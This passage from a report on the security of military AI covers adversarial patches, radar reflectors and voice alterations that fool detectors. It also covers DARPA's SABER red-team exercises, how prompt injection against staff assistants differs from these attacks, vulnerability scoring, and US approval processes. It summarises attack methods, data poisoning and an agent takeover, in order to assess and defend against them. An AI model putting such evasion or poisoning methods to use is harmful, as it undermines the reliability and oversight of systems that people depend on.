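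The ministry needs to know how long each gap between detections lasts, as well as the share of frames in which a patch works. Testers should measure the gaps with the same tracking software that the analysts will have.

### Metal reflectors against radar

The researchers next tried to hide vehicles from synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from echoes collected as the aircraft moves. This radar works at night and through vegetation. People need special training to read the images, so armed forces have a strong reason to automate reading them.

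A corner reflector is a metal object with three faces at right angles, which sends radar waves back towards their source. One a foot wide can look bright enough in a radar image to obscure nearby objects. It is cheap and easy to carry, and it does not have the patch's problem with distance.

The researchers trained a detector to find and identify ten types of military vehicle in public radar images pasted on to larger scenes. Its mean average precision was 57 per cent, which fell to 32 per cent when they added the simulated reflection of a corner reflector to the middle of each vehicle. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. An enemy would therefore have to put them on or beside the vehicles, where the bright spots might prompt someone to send a drone for a closer look. After the researchers retrained the detector on images with reflectors, its score recovered to 56 per cent.

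The researchers showed that recovery against only one trick, a small reflector in the middle of each vehicle. They did not test the retrained detector against new arrangements, although they expected that a large enough reflector, or several together, could blot out a scene completely. Retraining also requires the defender to know about the trick, and the researchers ran the whole test on a computer.

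Zhang and colleagues concluded that adding AI to radar does not create a weakness that an enemy would exploit in practice. They reasoned in part that an enemy able to transmit false echoes could also deceive human analysts, and so would have no reason to fool only the model. This is plausible where people study every image, but in their own scenario people see only what the model has detected, so fooling the model would be enough.

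### Disguised voices

The last set of experiments concerned signals intelligence, the interception and analysis of an enemy's transmissions. To keep the work unclassified, the researchers used public recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers and a public model that identifies a speaker from a list of known voices. The model was right 82 per cent of the time on average. The researchers then altered the recordings in four ways.

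| Alteration | Average accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 82 |
| Lower volume | 75 |
| Computed attack (Carlini-Wagner) | 70 |
| Added static | 56 |
| Lower sampling rate | 32 |

The sampling rate is the number of times per second that a recorder measures the sound. Reducing it by only 10 per cent seriously impaired the model's performance, yet a listener would not notice the change. This crude method worked much better than the attack that adds faint, calculated noise.

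The comparison put the computed attack at a disadvantage, because Carlini and Wagner had designed it to fool models that turn speech into text, not models that identify speakers. Against speech-to-text models, it can work every time if the attacker has full knowledge of the model. In one example, the researchers altered a recording of "we plan on retreating" so that a model transcribed it as "continue forward". The table therefore shows that the crude methods work well, but not that they beat computed attacks in general.

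When the researchers sent recordings over a real radio link, the attack failed. But the link was so noisy that the model could not transcribe unaltered speech either, so the trial was a poor test of the attack. They also pointed to FAKEBOB, an attack published in 2021 that needs no knowledge of the model's weights. It succeeded 70 to 100 per cent of the time when played aloud, though only in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone. Zhang and colleagues were less reassuring about voice models than about cameras and radar, and thought such attacks could be approaching practical use.

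The success of the crude methods should worry planners more than it reassures them, because an enemy with no knowledge of AI can lower a sampling rate, and a bad radio may do something similar by accident. A human listener would still recognise the voice, so in this case the model did introduce a new weakness, and it was easier to exploit than those usually described in academic papers.

### What the RAND experiments leave out

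Zhang and colleagues studied only attempts to hide things. They left decoys for later work, although decoys can fail far more often than attempts at hiding and still be useful to an enemy.

They also left out attacks delivered digitally, because an enemy inside the network could do worse than alter pictures. That excludes poisoned training data, which, as Lohn pointed out, an attacker can plant without breaking into the system. The distance limit on patches would not protect a poisoned detector, because its trigger can be a plain painted shape.

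The models were small and public, and the design of the three camera detectors dates from 2015. Newer detectors may resist old patches better, and newer patches may work from farther away. The researchers offered their success rates as context for thinking about the problem and warned that results depend on the model. But their scepticism about published attacks has some direct support, because they tried to reproduce many attacks from the literature and failed with some. They suspected that the original papers had reported only the best examples.

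### How SABER tests complete systems

DARPA has a programme on this question. According to the programme's page, *SABER*, the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". The call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), treats laboratory results as an upper bound on what an attack can do, and asks how close an enemy could get to that bound. Most earlier researchers had worked with a copy of the model and complete control over its input, and had ignored the work an enemy would have to do to obtain either.

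SABER will therefore build a red team and have it attack complete systems in two exercises. In one, the team will try to slow a driverless ground vehicle as it navigates off-road using cameras, lidar, radar and other sensors. In the other, it will try to make small helicopter-style drones fail in reconnaissance or strike missions. All the systems already exist, and DARPA chose types that military units could receive within one to three years.

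The red team may combine physical, cyber and electronic attacks. It might break into a network to copy a model's weights, use them to compute a patch, and print the patch on material that does not glare in sunlight. It might corrupt the data used for retraining, so that the model still does well on the test range but badly in one kind of terrain. Or it might use radio or light emissions to disturb the sensors. The attack has to work through the AI. Simply hacking the vehicle's steering would break the rules, because it would reveal nothing about the model.

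Such combinations matter because the RAND researchers examined each method alone. They expected an enemy to find it very hard to fool a camera, a radar and a radio interceptor at once. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) quotes programme manager Nathaniel Bastian as saying that nobody has fully explored how an enemy could combine the known weaknesses to cause real harm.

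The team starts without passwords, model weights or backdoors installed in advance. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the exercises will compare four levels of access: white-box, grey-box (partial knowledge), black-box and "hidden-box", which seems to mean that the attackers cannot send the system test inputs. This would repeat RAND's comparison of attackers with different levels of knowledge, but on real equipment and taking into account the effort needed to obtain that knowledge.

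SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a 24-month plan with four months of preparation, a nine-month exercise on ground vehicles, another on drones and a final stage for writing up the lessons. Each exercise includes four experiments, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. The first experiment uses only existing tools and provides a baseline.

Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, his slides for companies interested in taking part, gave a formula for the red team's effectiveness:

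R = 1 / (θ_P · P + θ_T · T + θ_C · C)

For the ground vehicle, P is its average speed under attack divided by its normal average speed. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each converted to a common scale. The three θs are the weights given to these factors, and they add up to one. If a vehicle normally averages 20 kilometres an hour and averages 10 under attack, P is 0.5. If T is 0.4, C is 0.3 and the weights are equal, the denominator is 0.4 and R is 2.5.

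DARPA wants R to rise 40 per cent above the baseline by the last experiment, which here means 3.5. The red team could reach that by cutting the attack's time and cost by about half, without slowing the vehicle any further. A cheaper attack increases the risk because more enemies can afford it, but a commander deciding whether to rely on the vehicle would need to see the loss of speed separately.

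### Results so far, and evidence from real use

DARPA does not appear to have published any SABER results as of early October 2026. It had planned to start in November 2025, but SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) gives 1 February 2026 as the date of the award to BAE Systems, a defence company. Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) values that award at $3.9 million. BidPulsar, a site that tracks government contracts, lists a $4.7 million award to Lockheed Martin on the same day. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

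If the 24 months began in February 2026 and DARPA has kept to its schedule, the ground-vehicle exercise started around June 2026 and the drone exercise will start around March 2027. Much of what the team learns may stay secret, because participants in the exercises need a security clearance and DARPA must approve anything they publish.

The war in Ukraine has not provided evidence that laboratory attacks work in the field. Bastian's slides show drones that identify targets and gun turrets that aim themselves, and cite a 2024 *New York Times* report on AI weapons in the war. These sources are evidence that such weapons are in use, but not that either side has fooled one with a computed pattern or poisoned its training data. If a drone missed its target, an observer would struggle to tell whether the cause was deception of the model, jamming, smoke, bad light or a poor model.

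Civilian cars provide a clearer example. Lohn recounts that in 2019 researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent released a video in which they made a Tesla veer while it was driving itself, by attacking one of its machine-learning components. A car passes close to objects on the road, so its camera captures them in detail, and an attacker knows roughly where it will go. Bastian's slides contrast SABER's two exercises in the same way, since the ground vehicle follows predictable paths while a drone may approach from any direction. Driverless supply trucks may therefore be easier to attack with patterns than the ministry's drone model, even if both use similar detectors.

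### Do the findings apply to language models?

Adversarial patches fail outdoors because of distance, angle, light and printing. This is RAND's main reason for doubting that attacks would work in practice, but it doesn't apply to prompt injection, because the text of an email reaches a language model with every character intact.

The paper left out digital attacks because the enemy would first have to break into the network. That reason does not apply to prompt injection, because staff themselves bring in the text that carries the attack.

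To keep a vehicle hidden, a patch must work in nearly every video frame, so one that works on 99 per cent of frames might not be good enough. An enemy who sends injected messages may need only one to work, and each new message is another chance to succeed, so even a success rate of 0.5 per cent, the lowest in the prompt injection competition, could still be dangerous.

Other laboratory findings do carry over to the field. Attackers often don't need access to the target model, because attacks transfer between language models as they did between the small image classifiers. The surrounding system also matters as much as the model. Lohn expected protection to come mostly from redundant components and people able to step in. Similarly, a staff assistant that cannot send email is safer whatever its model does. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that assessments of AI had focused too much on the model,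 and that testers needed to consider the sensors, data and communications around it. The flaws that CAISI combined to take over ChatGPT Agent's computer support his point.

Companies and government institutes have attacked language models many thousands of times, but mostly in simulated offices and on simulated company networks. Few published tests use a military headquarters' files, permissions and staff. SABER will not provide such tests, because DARPA has limited it to models that interpret sensor data and has excluded language models.

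## How does a finding become a judgement of military risk?

To judge what a weakness could do to a mission, a planner needs to know what the weakness is, how severe it is and who could exploit it. Security engineers catalogue and score flaws in ordinary software, and researchers have begun to adapt these methods to AI. The methods help identify a weakness, but the planner still has to work out the risk for each use of the system.

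### Describing and disclosing a weakness

The officer in the drone example has a paper in which printed patterns lowered a detector's confidence scores for three cars. A risk assessment needs a statement about the ministry's own system, for example that an enemy who lays a computed pattern on a vehicle's roof may cause the drone model to miss the vehicle. This statement describes the attack and the failure, but someone must test the model to find out how often the attack would succeed.

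In March 2020, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, published a note on the general weakness of neural networks to evasion attacks. The note covers networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical fix, but it recommended adversarial training and ordinary layers of protection around the model. It also warned that some other defences, which process the input first or hide the gradient, fail against an attacker who knows about them.

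A researcher who finds an ordinary flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing, a practice called coordinated disclosure. CERT/CC notified no vendor in this case, because the weakness does not belong to any one product. Waiting would have achieved little, since no fix was expected soon and researchers had published the method years earlier. A finding about one military model is different, because the contractor may be able to retrain the model, and until then a published pattern would give the enemy a tested design.

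In July 2022 CSET and Stanford University held a workshop on these problems for people from industry, universities and government. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn et al., 2023) reports that many participants wanted developers to disclose how they had traded security against performance, though many also thought developers should not have to publish every vulnerability. Organisations had no trusted forum for sharing news of attacks on their AI systems.

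### Finding it in a catalogue

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS divides an attack into tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 version listed 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies.

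To use the roof pattern, the enemy would first find out which public model the contractor started from, then obtain or train a similar model, compute the pattern on it, and put the pattern where the drone will film it. Listing these steps shows the ministry where it could interrupt the attack, for instance by asking the contractor not to name the public model in its advertising.

ATLAS also grades the maturity of each technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if someone has shown it on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. The grade applies to the technique in general. Evasion could be graded "realized" because a criminal fooled a bank's face recognition, even though that incident doesn't show that anyone can hide a lorry from a drone.

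MITRE now updates the ATLAS catalogue every month, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). A joint project with companies such as Microsoft and CrowdStrike has contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and expanded coverage of language models and agents. Assessors should therefore record which version they used.

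NIST's classification, by Vassilev and colleagues, sorts attacks by the type of model, the stage of the model's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In these terms, the roof pattern is an attack on the integrity of a detector already in use, by someone who controls part of its input. Du and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the model. If the ministry's red team works without that knowledge, the two attacks are classified differently and their success rates are not directly comparable. NIST (2025) planned to update the document every year.

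Public databases are little help in estimating how common an attack is. Krawczyk and colleagues found only 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports on the website of AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities. One report describes a text model that gave biased ratings to a neutral sentence about the country where a film was made, a flaw that involves no attacker. The much larger AI Incident Database had 1,366 incidents by March 2026, but it includes accidents, and contributors often leave optional details such as the attacker's intent blank.

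### Severity scores for software flaws

The main catalogue of flaws in ordinary software is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each entry a unique number. Organisations then grade each flaw's severity from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) sets out the eight questions behind a score in version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Four concern how easy the attack is: whether it works over a network or needs physical access, how complicated it is, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a user must act, for example by opening a file. The other four concern the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and whether the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component. A formula turns the answers into a number.

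CVE and CVSS work well for ordinary flaws in the software used to build AI. SecurityWeek's *Eight Vulnerabilities Disclosed in the AI Development Supply Chain* lists a flaw in a tool called MLflow, with a CVSS score of 9.8, that let an attacker write files of their choice. A contractor can look up the CVE number, check whether it has an affected version and install a corrected one.

Spring and colleagues tried to score the weakness described in CERT/CC's note, which has blank CVSS fields. CVSS scores are based on the reasonable worst case, so the researchers imagined an attacker who works over a network, needs no account and makes a self-driving car crash. The weakness scored 10.0, the maximum. They thought this score was probably unreasonable and suspected a flaw in CVSS.

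The score depends heavily on which use the assessor imagines. If the ministry treats the roof pattern as a complicated physical attack that harms only the integrity of the model's output, the same formula gives 4.2, which counts as medium. Even the word "physical" fits badly, because in CVSS it means that the attacker has to touch the vulnerable device, and this enemy touches only its own lorry.

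A weakness without a CVE number is easy to overlook. US rules require civilian agencies to fix all "known" vulnerabilities, which Spring and colleagues say people usually take to mean those in the National Vulnerability Database. That database lists only flaws with CVE numbers, and commercial scanning tools also tend to look for these. A scan of the ministry's computers could therefore find nothing wrong even though the drone model misses patterned vehicles.

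In April 2026 NIST, which runs the database, stopped routinely scoring the severity of flaws that the submitting organisation had already scored (NIST, 2026). It could not keep up with submissions, which had risen by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. Planners will therefore have to rely more often on the submitter's score, and the submitter may be the company that sells the product.

### Why AI weaknesses fit these systems badly

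An ordinary software flaw is usually either present in a given version or absent, but a detector's weakness is a matter of degree, because the same pattern may fool it often in summer and seldom in snow. Musser and colleagues explain that such weaknesses come from a complex interaction between training data and training method. Developers therefore struggle to predict them before training, and cannot test every possible input afterwards.

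The workshop's participants expected owners to leave more systems running with known vulnerabilities and to limit the harm in other ways, because retraining is costly and may not fix the weakness. A finding can go out of date when a contractor retrains the model on new footage, because the attack and the protection may both stop working on the new version. If each unit fine-tunes its own copy, testing one copy may reveal little about another.

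People may also disagree about whether something is an attack. Sunglasses make face recognition harder, but most people who wear them are not trying to deceive a computer. Similarly, a tarpaulin over a lorry may not be meant to deceive one. Spring and colleagues argue that a vulnerability depends on a system's surroundings as well as its software. Stickers on stop signs, for instance, became a problem for machine learning only when cars began to use it to read the signs.

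The workshop's participants judged that CVE, CVSS and coordinated disclosure were probably broad enough for many AI vulnerabilities, and saw no need for a separate system. Their view is more convincing for CVE, which numbers vulnerabilities, than for CVSS, which scores their severity. A number would let the researcher, the contractor and the ministry confirm that they mean the same weakness, even if nobody can repair it. But a severity score for a widely used detector has to cover both a supermarket car park and a battlefield, where the same weakness can have very different consequences.

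Newer proposals try to make scores reflect how a system is used. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) suggests dynamic scores and measures of impact specific to AI. It also proposes an AI bill of materials, an inventory of a system's components that includes the limits on its intended use. The inventory may be more useful to the ministry than a better score, because the ministry may not otherwise know which public model its detector came from.

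*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) multiplies likelihood by impact, with extra weight for severe outcomes. It then adjusts the result for the setting, the applicable rules and the protections in place, and simulates how much it could vary. Its 29 groups of vulnerability come from more than 1,200 recorded incidents. The simulation produces a range, which is more informative than a single number but still depends on the likelihoods the assessor enters. The recorded incidents are also mostly civilian failures, so they are weak evidence of what an enemy army will choose to do.

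### The risk matrix and an enemy who adapts

The planner also has to judge the threat. The workshop's participants suspected that attacks would be most common where hackers could make money or a state could gain a strategic advantage. CERT/CC estimated that an attack would need between seconds and weeks of computing on ordinary machines, so few enemies would lack the computing power, but they would still need a similar model and pictures of the site.

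Armed forces often combine the likelihood of a harm with its consequence in a risk matrix. The Pentagon's *Defense AI Guide on Risk*, a voluntary guide for its staff, divides likelihood into four bands: very unlikely (up to about 20 per cent), unlikely (21 to 50), likely (51 to 80) and very likely (above 80). Assessors first agree on what counts as a minor, modest, major or extreme consequence. They then read each risk's score from the matrix, choose protective measures and score the risk again to get the residual risk. In the guide's example, measures that turn a likely extreme event into a very unlikely one cut the score from 12 to 4.

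The guide also sorts risks into six categories, such as technological, operational and political, and adds up the scores in each. Decision makers set their own limits. They might require every risk to score below 6 and every category to total less than 30. If a system exceeds the limits, someone more senior has to decide.

The matrix makes people write down what could go wrong and agree on what they fear most, but the likelihoods are often guesses. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a student project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, assessed AI aids for air and missile defence. The systems were hypothetical, so the students could not quantify the risks and graded them from experience. They rated an attack through the network as fairly unlikely because most such systems have no internet connection.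 That reasoning does not apply to an enemy who puts a pattern in front of a sensor, which needs no network access.

The enemy can respond to the assessment, which is a larger problem. An attack, unlike a flood, may become more likely because a base has stopped preparing for it. The enemy can also switch methods. If the ministry finds a way to defeat printed patterns, the score for patterns will fall, but the enemy may hide just as many vehicles by using smoke or bribing a supplier.

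An enemy can also time its attacks to coincide with missions. Suppose it attacks on 15 days out of 100, which puts the attack in the guide's lowest band. If the force flies missions on only 20 of the 100 days, and all 15 attack days are among them, the enemy will attack on three out of four mission days.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an air force wants to know whether an enemy has placed an air-defence missile launcher at a particular site. Before anyone looks at the imagery, the chance that a launcher is there is 50 per cent. The air force uses a model that detects 80 per cent of launchers and gives a false alarm at 5 per cent of empty sites. The model examines the imagery and detects nothing.

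Bayes' rule gives the chance that a launcher is there anyway. It divides the probability that a launcher is present and missed by the total probability of no detection:

P(launcher | no detection) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.1 / 0.575 = 0.17

Here 0.2 is the share of launchers that the model misses, and 0.95 is the share of empty sites at which it reports nothing. The model's result cuts the chance that a launcher is present from 50 to 17 per cent.

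If the enemy covers its launchers with a pattern that cuts detection from 80 to 20 per cent, the model misses 80 per cent of them. The same calculation then puts the chance that a launcher is present, when the model detects none, at 0.4 / 0.875, or 46 per cent. The air force's estimate before the report was 50 per cent, so a report of no detection barely changes it.

The air force's intelligence staff think there is a 50 per cent chance that the enemy has such a pattern and, if it does, a 60 per cent chance that it would use one at this site. The chance of attack is therefore 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 per cent. The average detection rate is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, so the model misses 38 per cent of launchers. If it detects nothing, the chance that a launcher is present is 0.19 / 0.665, or 29 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 such sites, half of which have a launcher.

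| | No attack | 30% chance of attack | Certain attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers missed, out of 500 | 100 | 190 | 400 |
| Empty sites with no detection, out of 500 | 475 | 475 | 475 |
| All sites with no detection | 575 | 665 | 875 |
| Share of these with a launcher | 17% | 29% | 46% |

A weighted average of 17 and 46 would give only 26 per cent. The true figure is higher because the model more often detects nothing during an attack, so a report of no detection raises the probability that an attack is under way.

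The intelligence staff may also change their estimate of the chance of attack once the enemy learns that the air force relies on the model. If that estimate doubles to 60 per cent, the chance that a launcher is present when the model detects none rises to 37 per cent, even though nobody has altered the model or discovered a new weakness.

### Two uses of the same model

Suppose the air force uses the model only to choose which sites its analysts examine. They have 1,000 sites to search and time for 100, and they recognise a launcher whenever they look at one. Without an attack, the model flags 400 launchers and 25 empty sites, so the analysts find about 94 launchers in the 100 flagged sites they check. If the enemy covers every launcher, the model flags only 100 launchers along with the 25 empty sites. The analysts then find about 80, still far more than the roughly 50 they would find by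 picking sites at random.

The weakness may be tolerable in this use, but it can still do harm. When the analysts picked sites at random, they had a one in ten chance of finding any given launcher, but if they now look only at flagged sites, they will miss every launcher that the pattern hides. The enemy could exploit this by saving its best patterns for its most important launchers.

Suppose a commander has to send a helicopter past one site to collect two wounded soldiers, and will accept up to a 20 per cent chance that a launcher is there. If the model detects nothing and nobody has attacked it, the chance of a launcher is 17 per cent and the helicopter can go. If there is a 30 per cent chance that someone has attacked the model, the chance of a launcher after the same result is 29 per cent and the helicopter should not go. The risk passes the commander's limit once an attack is more than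 about 6 per cent likely. The Pentagon guide's lowest band, "very unlikely", runs from 0 to 20 per cent, so an assessor could rate the attack correctly and still clear a flight that exceeds the limit.

### Comparing it with the existing method

Even without an attack, the model misses one launcher in five, but the air force has no perfect alternative. Suppose it currently has analysts study the site in detail. They take six hours, catch 70 per cent of launchers and have the same false alarm rate as the model. When they report nothing, the chance that a launcher is present is 24 per cent.

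This also exceeds the commander's limit, so using the analysts instead of the model would not make the flight acceptable. Clearance by the model alone is safer than clearance by the analysts alone if the chance of an attack is below about 17 per cent. In this example the chance is 30 per cent, so clearance by the analysts is safer.

The analysts' six hours are a disadvantage, though, because launchers move. If one site in ten gains or loses a launcher in that time, the chance when the helicopter leaves is 29 per cent, the same as the model's figure with a 30 per cent chance of attack.

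The air force could also use both the model and the analysts. Suppose the pattern does not fool people, and the analysts are no more likely to miss the launchers that the model misses. If neither finds anything, the chance of a launcher is 11 per cent when the drone takes the picture and about 19 per cent six hours later. The commander must then choose between a 29 per cent chance of a launcher now and a 19 per cent chance after a wait that the wounded may not survive. Cruz and colleagues rate late decisions as a high risk in their study, because a crew that disagrees with the AI may take too long to act.

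Delay also has a downside when a ministry is deciding whether to field a model at all. If it holds back the site-searching model for six months to retrain it, the analysts will keep choosing sites at random and finding 50 launchers where they could have found 80 or more. A risk assessment that lists only the dangers of using the model would omit these missed launchers.

### What a report needs to state

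A planner can do these calculations only if the vulnerability report contains the necessary details. The table shows what testers of the invented launcher model might write.

| Detail | Example | Why the planner needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Model 2.3, retrained in March, with a cut-off of 0.5 | A later version may not have the same weakness |
| Attacker's access | The red team had a similar public model but not the real weights | It shows which enemies could repeat the attack |
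| Trials | The model detected 16 of 20 uncovered launchers and 4 of 20 covered ones | A percentage alone hides how few launchers the team tested |
| Conditions | Filmed from 3,000 metres in dry, sunny weather, with a new pattern | The result may not hold in rain, or once the pattern is dirty |
| Uncertainty | The true detection rate for covered launchers is plausibly between 6 and 44 per cent | The planner can see whether the decision would change within that range |

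The report should give results for uncovered launchers as well, because the planner needs the model's normal detection rate to see how much the attack lowers it. The report should also give the rate of false alarms at empty sites. Many attack papers omit this rate because the attack was only meant to hide an object from the model, but the planner cannot apply Bayes' rule without it.

The planner can then check whether this uncertainty affects the decision. If the attack is certain, a detection rate between 6 and 44 per cent means there is a 37 to 50 per cent chance that a launcher is present when none is detected. If the attack is 30 per cent likely, that chance is between 24 and 31 per cent. Both ranges are entirely above the commander's limit of 20 per cent, so 20 trials are enough to rule out this flight, even though they give a poor estimate of the attack's success rate.

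More trials would narrow the ranges but could not show how likely the enemy is to use the attack. That likelihood matters more here, because the chance of missing a launcher rises from 17 per cent if the enemy never uses the attack to 46 per cent if it always does. Testers seldom know enough about the enemy to estimate this likelihood, so they should report detection rates with and without the attack separately. Intelligence staff can then add their own estimate and revise it when the enemy changes its behaviour.

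## What must be shown before a military AI system is approved for use?

The United States has no single approval process for military AI. One official decides whether a system may run on military computers, testers check whether units can do their work with it, and senior officials review certain weapons that choose their own targets. A vulnerability report can affect all three steps, but it is not entirely clear from the rules who has to deal with a weakness such as the roof pattern.

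| | Cybersecurity authorisation | Operational test | Autonomous weapons review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people want to know | Is the risk of running the system acceptable? | Can typical units do their job with it? | May the forces develop and field this weapon? |
| Who can stop the system | The authorising official | The official in charge of the purchase, using the testers' evidence | Any of three senior Pentagon officials |
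| Does it cover the drone model? | Yes | Yes | Only if the model picks targets for a weapon |
| Does it cover the staff assistant? | Yes | Not under the current manual on testing AI | No |

Planners also need to know whether a document is binding. CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, explains that instructions and manuals set out what testing is required, while guidebooks describe how to do it. If a guidebook is the only document that covers an attack, a planner can't assume that anyone had to test for it.

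### Approving the model and the computers that run it

Every US military system needs a current authorisation before it operates. DoD's July 2025 tailoring guide adapts the usual security process to AI.

Suppose the drone model belongs to an American programme. The programme first works out how much harm would follow if an enemy learned the model's contents, corrupted its output or made it unavailable. This determines a starting list of security controls, such as access limits and activity logs. The programme can change the list, but it must record any changes in a security plan for the authorising official.

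The programme then assesses the model separately from its infrastructure, meaning the computers and software that host it. Only the infrastructure needs an authorisation to operate, but its file also contains evidence about the model, including its supplier and training history, an inventory of its software components, and the results of scans and security tests. A security assessor reviews the whole file, and the authorising official decides whether to accept the risk.

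The Australian experiment would therefore influence the decision only if somebody added it, or a test based on it, to the file. The guide sets no pass mark for the evidence and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, so two commands could reach opposite decisions from the same test results.

A programme can usually add a new model to an approved system without a new authorisation. Its security team has to check the model, and the authorising official decides whether the risk has changed enough to require a new authorisation. This is hard to judge for a retrained detector, because its accuracy and scan results may be the same as before even though different patterns now fool it.

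Authorising officials are not responsible for how well a model performs, although its performance should inform their decision. Responsibility is clear when somebody steals a password or a model is poor at recognising vehicles in snow. The roof pattern is an attack that makes the model perform badly, so a security official could reasonably leave it to the testers, who might assume that the security team had already dealt with it.

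### Matching attacks to security controls

For each stage of a system's life, the guide's appendix lists threats, drawn largely from MITRE ATLAS, and controls to consider. The threats at the development stage include data poisoning and the theft of training data, and the appendix lists about 200 controls for that stage. Some fit these threats closely, such as penetration testing, in which authorised testers try to break in. Others, such as automatic logout, are general security measures common on office networks.

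The appendix matches controls to threats only loosely. For systems already in use, it lists 23 threats, including evasion attacks, model theft and membership inference. A single paragraph of remedies covers all 23, recommending configuration control, identity checks, encryption, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring. These measures could prevent theft of the model's weights, but they would not stop an enemy from laying a printed sheet on a lorry to hide it from the model. Monitoring might eventually reveal that the model was detecting fewer vehicles.

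DoD describes the tables as a reasonable starting point, not a complete analysis. An assessor could confirm that every listed control was in place and still not know how often a patterned vehicle gets past the model. Evidence of that rate would have to come from testing in realistic, contested conditions, which another part of the guide calls for.

### Refusing a system or accepting a known flaw

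In each round of testing, the programme scans the infrastructure and, where relevant, the application software. If a scan finds a flaw graded high or critical, administrators fix it. AI specialists then retest the model in case the fix has changed how it behaves.

If a flaw cannot be fixed before deployment, the authorising official can either refuse the system or approve it and justify the decision in a plan of action and milestones, a document that tracks unresolved risks. The justification must describe the residual risk.

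This procedure applies to what the scans find in the infrastructure or application, which would not include the drone model's weakness to roof patterns. The programme must also track any unresolved risk from dropping a control. But the guide does not clearly apply the same procedure to a failed evasion test as to a critical software flaw, so a careful official would have to ask for that.

A system can receive only a conditional authorisation if steps were skipped or there is not enough evidence. An official may accept the risk of running a system without security monitoring, but must document the reasons and obtain an exception to policy.

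The guide itself is not binding, and parts of the armed forces may meet the underlying security rules in their own way. The guide does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation, but organisations should use it in their annual security reviews and, where feasible, when they upgrade a system.

A newer rule has made some of the guide's content compulsory for AI-assisted software development. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction in force since 8 September 2026. Programmes developing proprietary software may use only AI services that were built to the guide's security requirements and have formal approval. They must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a function that affects security or safety. They must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they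 used, which would help investigators if a model later turned out to contain a backdoor. These rules cover an AI tool that helps write the drone's software, but not the model that looks for vehicles.

### From periodic to continuous approval

Two months after DoD issued the guide, the Pentagon announced a replacement for the Risk Management Framework, the security process on which the guide is based. The Department of War (2025) said that the framework had relied too heavily on static checklists and manual work, which had left systems vulnerable and delayed secure equipment. The replacement, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, has five phases.

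| Phase | What happens |
|---|---|
| Design | Engineers build security into the system's structure |
| Build | They put the secure design into practice as the system reaches initial operating capability |
| Test | Testers validate and stress the system before full operating capability |
| Onboard | Automated monitoring begins when units receive the system |
| Operations | Dashboards and alerts show threats as they appear |

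Initial operating capability usually means that the first units can use a system. If a programme followed these phases literally, some units could have the drone model before testers had finished stress-testing it. The announcement does not explain how the phases apply to AI. None of its ten principles, which include automation, continuous monitoring, reuse of earlier assessments and tests based on real threats, is specific to AI. The September 2026 instruction still refers to the tailoring guide, so the guide evidently remains in use under the new system.

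Continuous monitoring suits ordinary software because a newly discovered flaw can appear on a dashboard the next day. It is much less likely to reveal that a pattern has hidden a lorry from an AI system, because the dashboard would show nothing unusual.

Someone would have to compare the model's reports with another source. Suppose a pattern hides 100 vehicles from the model in a week, and analysts check a random 1 per cent of the footage themselves. They would find one hidden vehicle on average, but have about a 37 per cent chance of finding none.

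### Testing with pictures the contractor has not seen

The authorising official looks at security, while testers look at whether the whole system works. Contractors and programme staff first run developmental tests to find faults early enough to fix them. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives advice on these tests. Jamison (2026) reports a new manual on developmental testing for cybersecurity in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*.

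Operational tests come later, with typical users in realistic conditions. The main rules for AI are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). The manual divides a model's data into four collections. Developers train the model on one, adjust it with another, and share a third with the testers so that both groups measure the model in the same way. The testers keep the fourth to themselves.

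This last collection must share no examples with the other three. It must represent real operations, include conditions absent from the model's training, and allow for erroneous inputs.

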